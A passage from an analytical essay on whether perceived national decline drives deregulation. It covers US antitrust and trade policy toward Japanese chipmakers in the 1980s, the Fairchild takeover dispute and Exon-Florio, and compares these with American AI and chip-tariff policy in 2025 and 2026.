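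Competition from Japan probably influenced Democrats the most. Reagan's officials wanted looser antitrust law for many reasons, and Republican senators tended to deny that joint research carried any risk. Some Democrats, such as Senator Howard Metzenbaum, disliked weakening private lawsuits but accepted the final compromise, which they would have had less reason to do without a foreign threat.

The Act also changed how the law treated foreign competition. In its 1980 guide, the Justice Department had refused to excuse a venture on the ground that it would help American firms compete against foreign ones. The House and Senate negotiators who settled the Act's final text told courts to count foreign research when deciding how much of a field a venture controlled. Firms that dominated research at home could therefore collaborate if they faced enough competition abroad.

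### How companies used the Act

By the end of January 1986, thirty-two ventures had registered, and fifteen of them appeared to be older than the Act. Some worked on computers, chips and telecommunications, but most were in fields such as steel, concrete, truck transmissions and oil drilling. The Justice Department also cleared a venture that brought together all four American makers of centrifugal pumps. In a survey of economists, 85 percent expected the Act to increase joint research, but their most common prediction was a tiny increase.

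Registrations rose until 1995 and then fell sharply. The National Science Foundation's table, *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, lists 115 new alliances in 1995 and 22 in 2003. To look for the cause, Link and colleagues compared monthly registrations from 1985 to 1998 with several economic measures, and found more registrations when American firms had a smaller share of the world's high-technology markets. That share rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998, while registrations fell. Federal money for joint projects also fell, as the budget of the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program dropped from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998.

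This fits the idea that firms cooperate when they feel threatened from abroad. But fourteen years is a short period for separating the effect of foreign competition from the effects of subsidies and everything else that changed in the 1990s. Link and colleagues had also expected firms to register more ventures in bad times, and found the opposite. Their figures count registrations rather than research, and a company could cooperate without registering or register a project it would have run anyway.

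### US Memories and the 1993 extension

American firms next tried to make chips together. By 1988 DRAMs were scarce and expensive, and most American producers had left the business. Two industry associations set up a task force to consider a joint American supplier, and IBM offered in March 1989 to license its DRAM technology to such a group, according to the American Institute of Physics. Seven companies launched US Memories that June, and Sanford Kane left IBM to run it. IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard mainly wanted chips for their computers, while Intel, AMD, LSI Logic and National Semiconductor were chipmakers.

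The 1984 Act did not cover manufacturing, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) noted at the launch that the venture might face antitrust objections. The venture ran out of support first. Kane originally planned to raise $1 billion, half from the partners and half from Wall Street, to build three plants. When investors balked, he cut the plan to one plant, with $150 million from the partners and $200 million from Wall Street, on condition that buyers committed in advance to 75 percent of the output.

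The venture ended in January 1990 after a meeting at a Dallas hotel, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990). In front of representatives of eleven companies, the chairman wrote on a poster board how much money each would invest and how many chips each would buy. The investments did not reach $150 million, and only IBM and Digital Equipment would promise to buy a large part of their chips from the venture. The shortage had ended and prices were falling. Kane complained that American companies "think tactically, not strategically", but a computer maker that could buy cheap Japanese chips had good reason not to commit to an untested supplier.

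The failure of US Memories weakens the 1984 argument for loosening antitrust law. Its backers included some of the richest companies in the industry, and it had the government's "blessing", according to Time's *No Thanks, No Memories*. Antitrust law did not cause the failure, so a looser law would not have prevented it.

Congress loosened the law anyway in 1993, when Public Law 103-42 extended the rule of reason and single damages to joint production, though a venture could use existing factories only for a new product or technology. To get the lower damages, a production venture also had to have its main plants in the United States, and any foreign owners had to come from countries whose antitrust law treated Americans equally well. Congress said the purpose was to strengthen American competitiveness in world markets. American chipmakers had regained the lead by then, so perceived decline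 in chips cannot explain the timing, although other industries were still worried.

### What else Washington loosened and tightened

Other changes of the period seem to weaken the claim that decline leads to deregulation. Some deregulation had little to do with Japan, and some responses to foreign competition added restrictions.

| Year | Measure | Effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Justice Department drops its case against IBM | Looser | The case had no merit |
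| 1982 | Antitrust immunity for certified export ventures | Looser | More exports |
| 1984 | Merger guidelines that count foreign competitors | Looser | Markets had become international |
| 1984 | National Cooperative Research Act | Looser | Foreign competition, especially from Japan |
| 1984 | Semiconductor Chip Protection Act | Stricter | Copying of chip designs |
| 1986 | Proposal to end most triple damages | Looser, but Congress did not pass it | Weak trade position |
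| 1988 | Presidential power to block foreign takeovers | Stricter | National security |
| 1993 | Antitrust protection for joint production | Looser | Competitiveness in world markets |

The Reagan administration was relaxing antitrust enforcement in general. It let General Motors build small cars in a joint venture with Toyota, a decision that cannot have been meant to help beat Japan. Chrysler sued to stop the venture, then dropped the suit a day before announcing its own joint venture with Mitsubishi. The administration tried and failed to make the 1984 Act a model for antitrust law as a whole. The negotiators in Congress had written that limiting research cases to single damages set no precedent, and Congress kept triple damages for nearly everything else.

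The clearest counterexample is the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which Reagan signed in November 1984, four weeks after the antitrust change. A chip's circuit layout was expensive to design and cheap to copy from photographs, and neither patents nor copyright protected it well. Congress gave the owner of a layout ten years of exclusive rights, but let competitors take a chip apart and study it to design their own. Foreign companies could get the same protection if their governments offered it to Americans, and Japan passed a similar law in 1985.

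Within a month, chipmakers won a looser law on joint research and a stricter one on copying. Lobbying helps explain why the laws changed in opposite directions, since both gave the American industry something it wanted, but perceived decline does not explain it. Fear of Japanese competition helped the industry win both laws and probably brought the antitrust change sooner, but Congress used that fear to justify whatever seemed likely to help American firms, whether that meant fewer rules or more.

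### American AI rules in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration set out to deregulate AI on a larger scale. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to undo measures that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance" and to write an action plan. Biden's officials had also seen AI as a race, so that belief alone does not explain the change.

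In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban, argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Republican governors and some Republican senators objected that the ban would wipe out state protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, though many of those senators also wanted to beat China. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters, including Cruz, voted to remove the ban after a compromise collapsed.

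The administration acted without Congress. In its July 2025 Action Plan, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so these laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

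Meanwhile, states were adding rules. In September 2025 California required developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, days after Trump's order.

In the Action Plan, the administration had told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden in case they burdened innovation. Yet by October 2026 the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The administration regarded rules as a handicap in the race with China, but it was investigating two of the companies it relied on to win. The FTC was enforcing existing law, not making new rules.

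### Does deregulation help a country win?

Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal, and asks whether deregulation would serve it. He finds that the belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that safety rules slow companies down substantially, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall.

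Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing to how fast Chinese models have caught up. He also disputes the assumption that rules are a heavy drag, arguing that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty and that environmental standards pushed carmakers towards electric cars. He cites a research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable evidence about factories and cars, but companies in those industries compete over years rather than months.

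His objection to the last assumption is the most important, because it implies that a country could win the race and still be less safe. He argues that dropping checks on models would leave the United States itself more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons that small groups could build with AI's help, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

Abiri also finds some deregulation in China. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, the Chinese government dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. American companies were therefore competing against rivals that were still regulated.

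Supporters of lighter rules can reply that Abiri defends well-designed rules, while they object to fifty states each writing their own. OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork" of state laws risked slowing innovation, and Google asked for a single federal framework that would override state rules on frontier models. A company can meet a national standard once, but conflicting definitions and deadlines take up its time without making its models safer. Supporters can add that lawmakers do not yet know which precautions work and can write a rule later, whereas a lost lead is hard to regain. But a serious accident or attack may be just as hard to undo.

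The argument for a single standard is good, but it does not support the ban that the House passed, which would have blocked state rules without setting a federal standard. Congress also overrode state law in 1984, when it applied its rule of reason and limits on damages to state antitrust suits as well as federal ones. But the 1984 law gave courts a federal standard to apply instead, and it kept the right to sue.

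## The 1986 Semiconductor Trade Agreement

In July 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its chipmakers from selling memory chips too cheaply. In a secret letter, it also acknowledged that the American industry expected foreign firms to win a fifth of Japan's chip market. The antitrust change of 1984 had cost other American companies almost nothing, but this agreement made computer makers pay more for memory. It therefore clearly shows who turns fear of decline into policy and who pays for that policy.

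The fullest account is by Irwin, who worked for the President's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987. The Council had doubted the chipmakers' case, and Irwin is a critic of the agreement. But he draws heavily on the memoir of Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce Department official who did most to help the chipmakers, so his account represents both sides.

### The chipmakers' complaint

The Semiconductor Industry Association was a small lobby, with only 13 staff even in 1992 and an office in San Jose, near its members. It spent about $1 million a year in Washington in the mid-1980s, and its members' chief executives did much of the lobbying themselves. In 1982 it admitted IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and AT&T, whose size gave it more influence with politicians. These companies made chips for their own machines but also bought many from others, so they did not want higher chip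 prices. Because of them, the association never filed a dumping complaint. It campaigned instead for access to the Japanese market, which nobody at home was likely to oppose.

The slump of 1985 made the campaign urgent. The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents by mid-1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. Merchant producers went from a pretax profit of more than 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent. The main cause was weak demand. American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 percent. Japanese chipmakers also lost money and laid off workers.

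On 14 June 1985 the association filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Its best evidence was market share. In 1984 American firms had 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in other markets, mostly Asian, but only 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had stayed near 10 percent for a decade, although Japan had dropped its formal quotas in 1975.

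Government economists found this unconvincing. Each country's firms led in their home market, as one would expect even without trade barriers. Japan's big electronics companies also made many of their own chips, and excluding those, foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market. The association could point to close ties between Japanese suppliers and customers, which did make it hard for outsiders to sell. But the US government had used Section 301 only against the acts of other governments, so the association had to blame the Japanese government for what were mostly private companies' habits.

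The association also had to keep its members together. Intel and AMD supported a draft that called for limits on Japanese imports if talks failed, but IBM and other large buyers objected, and the association removed the demand. It then won the support of the American Electronics Association, which represented many chip buyers. The makers of chip-manufacturing equipment publicly opposed the petition because Japanese factories were their best customers, but they seem not to have lobbied against it.

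### Three dumping cases

Micron Technology, a small company in Boise, Idaho, that made only memory chips, did not belong to the association or share its caution. On 24 June 1985 it filed a dumping complaint over 64K DRAMs against NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor also departed from that caution and filed a complaint over EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and later DRAMs on its own initiative. Prestowitz had proposed the case as "shock treatment" to strengthen the American position in talks with Japan.

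Commerce soon announced that Japanese firms were dumping. It preliminarily estimated that the fair value of the newer DRAMs was on average 39.68 percent above their American price, and more than 108 percent above it for one firm. Commerce based fair value on its own estimate of what the chips should have cost in Japan, including a profit of at least 8 percent, so a firm could be found to be dumping while making money. The one Japanese company that gave verifiable profit figures for its 64K chips had earned more than 8 percent on them in the first half of 1985.

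The International Trade Commission, which decides whether dumping has harmed an American industry, ruled for Micron in May 1986 by four votes to two. One of the dissenters, Anne Brunsdale, noted that Japan's share of American consumption of these chips had fallen from 29.3 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. Her figures undermine the idea that a flood of imports had caused the losses. They do not fully rebut Micron's case, because DRAMs had a single world price, and extra Japanese output could lower the price in America even without exports to the United States.

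### A divided administration

According to Prestowitz, the Commerce Department and the Office of the US Trade Representative sympathised with the petition, while the State, Treasury and Defense departments and the National Security Council thought Japan's market was already open and blamed poor American management. Economists at the White House and the Justice Department feared that the remedy would be a cartel.

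National security concerns helped the chipmakers less than their talk of a strategic industry would suggest. The CIA worried about depending on foreign chips, but the Pentagon stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials liked buying cheap parts from an ally. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. The industry never seriously considered applying under Section 232 of a 1962 law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

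The trade deficit probably did more to change the administration's mind. The strong dollar had widened it, and Reagan's officials feared that Congress would force them to punish countries that sold more to America than they bought from it. Opening a foreign market let them look tough without closing the American one. In May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if the talks failed.

Personal connections mattered too. Alan Wolff, the association's lawyer, had worked in the Ford administration with Clayton Yeutter, the trade representative, and Yeutter's deputy. Senator Alan Cranston of California arranged meetings with George Shultz, the secretary of state, and the association's charts of market shares impressed Shultz. The State Department, which usually defended Japan, then put up little resistance.

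Good lobbying, rather than a technology race, may explain much of the chipmakers' success. Irwin says the dispute followed the same pattern as earlier ones over textiles, televisions and cars, in which an American industry complained and Japan agreed to restrain its exports. But the chipmakers won concessions that those industries had not, including a target for sales in Japan and a promise about prices in other countries. Irwin calls their demands unprecedented. The belief that chips were special probably helps explain the extra concessions.

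### The agreement and the side letter

The two governments reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, just before the deadline for the next dumping rulings. Only officials could attend the formal talks in Washington, but the association's representatives often sat in the next room, ready to advise on what they would accept.

Japan agreed to prevent dumping in the United States, and Washington suspended its dumping cases in return. Japan also agreed to monitor prices in other countries. American chipmakers had insisted on this, since cheap Japanese chips could otherwise take their customers in Europe and Asia. The agreement was unclear about what Japan had to do if it found dumping there.

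The public text on access to Japan was vaguer still. In it, the Japanese government promised only to encourage companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would reach slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years, and said that it "considers that this can be realized". Yeutter had asked for 20 percent while in Tokyo that May. His office would not show the letter to other American agencies, although the Financial Times had printed parts of it before the talks ended.

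The secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it also made the promise hard to enforce. Washington treated 20 percent as a commitment but could not produce the text to prove it, and Tokyo said it had guaranteed nothing.

### How the price floors worked

Japanese firms reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which used them to set a minimum American price for each firm every quarter, called its "foreign market value". The minimums varied by firm so that efficient firms could charge less.

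Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one Japanese firm's average cost is $2.50 a chip, including research and plant, and another's is $2. Adding an 8 percent profit gives price floors of $2.70 and $2.16. Demand then drops and the price in Asia falls to $1.80. Making one more chip costs either firm only 50 cents in materials and labour, so both would sell at $1.80 and put the remaining $1.30 towards their fixed costs. They can do so in Asia but not in the United States. An American computer maker that needs a million chips pays at least $2.16 million, while a rival in Asia pays $1.8 million.

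Costs also fell faster than the government could measure them. If the first firm doubles its total output within the quarter and its costs fall by the usual 20 percent, it makes a chip for $2. Its price floor should drop to $2.16, but it stays at $2.70, 25 percent too high, until Commerce has new figures.

The Commerce Department based its first price floors, issued in August 1986, on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. The association supplied better data, and prices came down the next quarter. Traders bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and reportedly smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so at a price difference of $2 a single trip saved a buyer more than $40,000.

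### The tariffs of 1987

MITI now had to make private companies charge more, but it had no legal power to set their prices or output. It published production forecasts as a hint to cut back, and it could delay export licences for firms that ignored them. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in output. The American association accused it of creating artificial shortages, although cutting output was the obvious way to raise prices, as the association had asked. Prestowitz saw the irony of free-traders asking Japan to run "a government-led cartel".

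By then the Reagan administration had given Japan 60 days to show that it was complying. Japanese chips were still selling cheaply in other countries. The CIA lured Oki sales agents into deals below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. The foreign share of Japan's market had barely moved, from 8.5 percent before the agreement to 8.6 percent in the second half of 1986. The Senate voted 93 to 0 for enforcement. Even agencies that had disliked the agreement now wanted to enforce it, because another failed deal with Japan would have hurt the administration in Congress.

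On 27 March 1987 Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, and on 17 April he imposed them. They covered laptop and desktop computers, televisions and power tools. Officials attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in Japan's market. The tariffs affected less than 0.4 percent of American imports from Japan, but they were the first such retaliation against Japan since the war. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese companies that they had better listen to the ministry.

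Japanese companies complied. By November 1987 the administration had lifted the tariffs it imposed over dumping, and it kept the rest until 1991. In 1988 a panel of GATT, the body that then oversaw world trade rules, upheld a European complaint against Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries, and Japan announced that it would stop.

### Who paid

DRAM prices normally fall steeply as a generation ages, but the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Booming demand for computers would have pushed prices up anyway, but MITI's restraint had also discouraged Japanese firms from adding capacity. From 1989 American prices stayed well above the official floors, so the floors no longer explained them. Irwin suspects that Japanese firms had learned from the controls to hold back output together. EPROMs also had price floors, but their prices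 did not jump in the same way. American firms still made them, so Japanese producers had less power over the price.

Japanese companies made about $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. Among American merchant producers, only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs and could benefit directly. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. None of the American firms that had left the business came back.

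Irwin cites a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement was worth $260 million to American chipmakers and $835 million to foreign ones, and cost American buyers $1.2 billion. Buyers therefore lost about $4.60, on that estimate, for every dollar that American chipmakers gained. By another rough calculation, one job was lost in computer manufacturing for each job saved in DRAM production.

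The chip buyers were slow to fight back. The American Electronics Association could not agree on a position because its members included chipmakers. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project, which copied the chipmakers' methods by keeping a small staff and having chief executives lobby in person. Yeutter's successor, Carla Hills, could not satisfy both groups, so her office told them to settle the matter between themselves. In October 1990 the two groups proposed dropping the price floors and keeping the 20 percent target, with an extra year to reach it. The new agreement of June 1991 followed their proposal closely.

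Andrew Dick, an economist who commented on Irwin's study, took this as a sign that the chipmakers were weaker than they looked, since they could not keep the protection they had won. But the price floors lasted five years, and the computer makers took more than two of those years to organise.

### A market opened or a cartel created

To almost everyone's surprise, foreign firms' share of Japan's chip market reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, more than double its 1986 level. Supporters of the agreement took this as proof that negotiating for a specific result works where years of talks about principles had failed. Japanese and American firms also began to cooperate more closely, which may have increased later sales more than the market-share target did.

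Critics called the agreement managed trade, in which governments fix prices or market shares. The rise in the foreign share of Japan's chip market to 20.2 percent does not prove that the market had been closed, because MITI's pressure on companies to buy foreign chips would have raised the share in an open market too. Irwin thinks this pressure and American firms' greater effort in Japan probably explain most of the rise. He found little support for the idea that Japanese buyers had simply come to need more microprocessors, an American speciality. The share slipped to about 18 percent by mid-1993, and Washington asked for emergency talks.

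The agreement's market-share target increased American sales at little cost to American buyers, though European producers had reason to fear that Japan would favour American chips over theirs. The price floors, however, worked much like a cartel and mainly enriched the Japanese firms they were meant to restrain. Irwin (1996) concludes in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that the agreement had little to do with the later recovery of the American industry.

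The price floors also helped new competitors. South Korean firms were outside the agreement, so they could expand while MITI held Japanese output down and prices were high. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* (Bown, 2020) reports that South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989. The size of the jump is uncertain because the customs categories changed between the two years, but the share was still 16 to 18 percent in the late 1990s. Samsung had decided to make DRAMs in 1983, using technology licensed from Micron, so the agreement sped up its entry but did not cause it.

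In 1992 Micron filed a dumping case against the Korean firms too. South Korea offered a deal like Japan's, with monitored prices and more purchases of American chips. Micron preferred duties and the Commerce Department agreed, but the final duties were between 0.74 and 7.19 percent. Micron gained very little, and the other American chipmakers lost a chance at lower Korean tariffs.

### Why chipmakers opposed the trade war with China

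In 2017 the Trump administration opened a Section 301 investigation into China without waiting for an industry to petition, and in July 2018 it put 25 percent tariffs on Chinese chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which had led the campaign against Japan, strongly opposed the tariffs, though it shared the administration's complaints about Chinese subsidies and technology theft. It also objected when the administration restricted sales of American chips and chipmaking tools to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020.

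Bown attributes the change to how the industry had developed. In the 1980s American firms mostly made their own chips and competed with Japanese firms that did the same. By 2020 many leading American firms, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, only designed chips and paid factories in Asia to make them. Less than 15 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity was in the United States, and more than a third of the American industry's revenue came from sales to companies in China. By then the association's members included Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

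The contrast is real but a little too sharp. In 1985 the association persuaded Washington and Tokyo to abolish most of their tariffs on chips, because American firms assembled many of their products in Asia and shipped 75 percent of America's chip imports themselves. Even then it opposed a tariff that its own members would pay. It wanted its rivals to charge more, which by 2018 was hard to arrange without raising its members' own costs.

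The Trump administration borrowed one idea from the 1986 agreement. In the Phase One agreement of 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including chips and chipmaking equipment. But other American officials were restricting sales of those products to the Chinese companies most likely to buy them.

### Chip tariffs and lobbying in 2026

In January 2026 the second Trump administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a national security law that chipmakers had not used in 1985. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains that the tariff applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, which cover the processors used for AI. It has seven exemptions, and the one for American data centres removes most of its effect.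 Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. At 25 percent, the tariff on those imports would have been about $36 billion.

The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep the data-centre exemption, but had published nothing by late August. In June, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents Amazon, Google and other large buyers of chips, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the economy about $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. These figures are probably high, because a lobby paid for the estimate. Other technology groups warned that wider tariffs would slow data-centre construction and weaken America's position in AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip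 Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*.

Chip buyers are therefore much better placed than they were in 1986. Computer makers organised only after prices had risen, whereas data-centre operators had an exemption from the first day. Lobbying may explain this, but the administration also wanted data centres built quickly. Both sides can now appeal to the idea of a race. Officials can say that America needs its own chip factories to stay ahead, and cloud companies can say that it needs cheap chips.

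The companies also want different things from chip policy, much as IBM and Micron did. Nvidia objected in January 2025 to new limits on where it could sell its AI chips, and it has also fought the limits on sales to China. Microsoft, a cloud company, asked the Trump administration that February to lift caps on AI-chip exports to friendly countries such as Switzerland and India. Anthropic, which develops AI models, called in March for tighter export controls on national security grounds. OpenAI, another model developer, asked in October for the tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centres and servers.

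Each company's request fits its interests fairly well. A chip designer loses sales when exports stop, while an AI developer may gain if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Anthropic's interest does not make its argument wrong or insincere, but it is a reason to judge the argument on the evidence about security. Officials should also have judged Micron's claim that dumping was destroying its industry on the evidence.

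By December 2026 the administration was threatening much broader tariffs. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and that others should expect a duty, as The Korea Times reported in *Lutnick* (2026). Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026) reports that Trump warned in early December of tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, for companies without American plants. Reagan's officials wanted Japanese firms to raise their prices in 1986, whereas Trump's want foreign firms to move their factories to the United States.

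South Korea is now in the position Japan once held. Two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK Hynix, have more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market, close to Japan's 75 percent in 1986. The US Trade Representative cited this concentration in a Section 301 case when proposing extra duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products. The proposal exempts chips because Section 232 already covers them, the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported. The January chip tariff covers only certain logic chips, so neither measure seems to apply to Korean memory unless the administration widens that tariff.

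Washington has also made it harder for the Korean companies to do what it asks. Solidigm, an SK Hynix subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory-chip plants in New York State and expected profits from an expanded factory in Dalian, China, to help pay for them. Washington did not approve shipping more American chipmaking equipment to Dalian, and Solidigm cancelled the New York plants.

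## Foreign takeovers and sales to the Soviet Union: Fairchild and Toshiba

In October 1986, about two months after the chip agreement with Japan took effect, Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling California chipmaker. American officials had no legal power to stop the sale, but they pressured Fujitsu into dropping it. In 1988 Congress passed an act that gave the president the power to block such sales and punished Toshiba for selling machine tools to the Soviet Union. Both measures added restrictions at the height of the alarm over Japan, so they count against the claim that countries deregulate when they believe they are declining.

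### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

Robert Noyce developed the first practical integrated circuit at Fairchild before leaving to start Intel. Other former employees ran AMD and National Semiconductor. Fairchild was the world's largest chipmaker in 1966, but in 1986 it ranked fourteenth and lost $93 million on sales of $488 million. It already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil-services company Schlumberger, which had paid $425 million for it in 1979 and was losing patience. Fairchild's president, Donald Brooks, feared that Schlumberger would close the company or break it up, so he went to Japan and invited Fujitsu to bid. Fujitsu offered about $200 million.

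The Reagan administration argued about the sale for nearly five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), which draws on interviews. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, objected that Japanese firms had damaged the American industry by dumping and would now profit by buying one of its weakened companies. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, feared that Japanese companies would buy other American chipmakers next. The Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Council and the White House economists wanted to keep welcoming foreign investors. Pentagon officials were split, because some expected Fujitsu to bring in technology that the American military could use.

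The general security argument was weak, and one official called the issue "a red herring". Defence contractors bought 35 to 45 percent of Fairchild's output, but none of them relied on the company as the only source of a technology, and it did no classified work directly. The government had dealt with the risks of foreign ownership in 1979, when Schlumberger set up a New York subsidiary to run Fairchild, and nobody had opposed the sale to Schlumberger.

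Bryen did have one good argument. Cray Research, the leading maker of supercomputers, bought a fast type of chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild, and Fujitsu made supercomputers too. If Fujitsu bought Fairchild, it would control both suppliers and could keep the best chips for its own machines. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, relied on Cray's computers and was worried. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, made no supercomputers, so this objection did not apply to it. But officials could have asked Fujitsu to guarantee Cray's supply, or to leave the part of Fairchild that made these chips out of the sale.

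The Pentagon's lawyers could find no legal way to block the deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of officials from several agencies, could only give advice, and it had not opposed any investment in its ten years. The Justice Department could have sued under antitrust law but had no strong case. Opponents used the antitrust review to delay the sale. In mid-December the Justice Department demanded so much extra data that the companies would need months to assemble it. A Justice official denied that the purpose was to cause a delay, though one opponent admitted doing everything "within the law" to cause one.

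CFIUS could not agree on the sale and sent the question to the Cabinet. In March 1987 Baldrige told reporters that he opposed the sale, and five days later Fujitsu and Schlumberger abandoned the deal. "There were no legal avenues open to the government to oppose it," Schlumberger's spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987). No agency ruled against the deal, though some later reports state that the government blocked it.

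National Semiconductor then bought Fairchild for $122 million, and the antitrust agencies cleared the purchase within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*. Fujitsu's offer had valued the whole company at about $250 million, roughly twice as much. National's head, Charles Sporck, had publicly criticised Fujitsu's bid. He may have sincerely feared for the industry, but National gained the most from that fear. Brooks told Tech Monitor that competitors had kept stirring up the security issue.

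### The Exon-Florio provision

Senator James Exon of Nebraska had written to officials during the dispute, urging them to keep vital defence industries in American hands. In 1987 he and Representative James Florio of New Jersey proposed giving the president power over foreign takeovers that affected "national security and essential commerce". The Treasury objected that this would make almost any economic worry a security matter. Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill partly because of these words, according to *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (Jackson, 2013), a study for Congress. Congress removed "essential commerce", and Reagan signed the bill in August 1988.

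*Public Law 100-418* (1988) let the president suspend or prohibit any merger, acquisition or takeover that would put an American business under foreign control. The president first had to find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act in a way that threatened national security, and had to judge that other laws, apart from the one on economic emergencies, were inadequate to protect it. Courts could not review these findings. The president had 30 days after written notice to decide whether to investigate, 45 days to investigate and 15 days to announce a decision. If the sale had already gone through, the government could ask a court to make the buyer sell.

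Congress did not define "national security", but it listed factors the president could consider, including the domestic production that defence would need and the effect of foreign control on the industry's ability to meet that need. Buyers did not have to notify anyone, but those who didn't risked an order to sell the company years later, so most had good reason to ask first.

The new power might not have stopped Fujitsu. Fujitsu's nationality was not evidence of what it would do, though its interest in hampering Cray might have been. The president would also have made the decision, and most of his economic advisers favoured the sale. The government used the power sparingly at first. GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, counted about 240 deals that CFIUS had considered by February 1990. CFIUS fully investigated six of them, and the president blocked one, ordering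 a Chinese firm to sell an American maker of aircraft parts. No Japanese company had lost a deal to a presidential order, although the threat of one may have deterred some buyers.

GAO found that the hardest part of each case was predicting how a foreign owner would behave, and that no one was tracking the broader trend. CFIUS examined deals one at a time, and the Pentagon could not identify the firms that supplied its contractors, so officials could not tell how much of the chip industry's lower tiers had come under foreign ownership. In 1992 Congress added a factor for the president to consider, the effect of a takeover on American "technological leadership" in areas that mattered to security. American firms regained the lead in chips that same year, so the fear behind the change was becoming outdated as it became law.

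### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

The United States and fifteen allies used the Coordinating Committee (COCOM), based in Paris, to restrict what their companies could sell to communist countries. COCOM could not enforce the restrictions, so each government had to police its own exporters. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for cutting ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them.

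The machines could move in nine directions, or axes, at once, so they could cut a propeller's curved blades very smoothly. A smoother propeller makes less noise, and navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. COCOM's rules let companies sell controls for two axes freely but required special permission for more.

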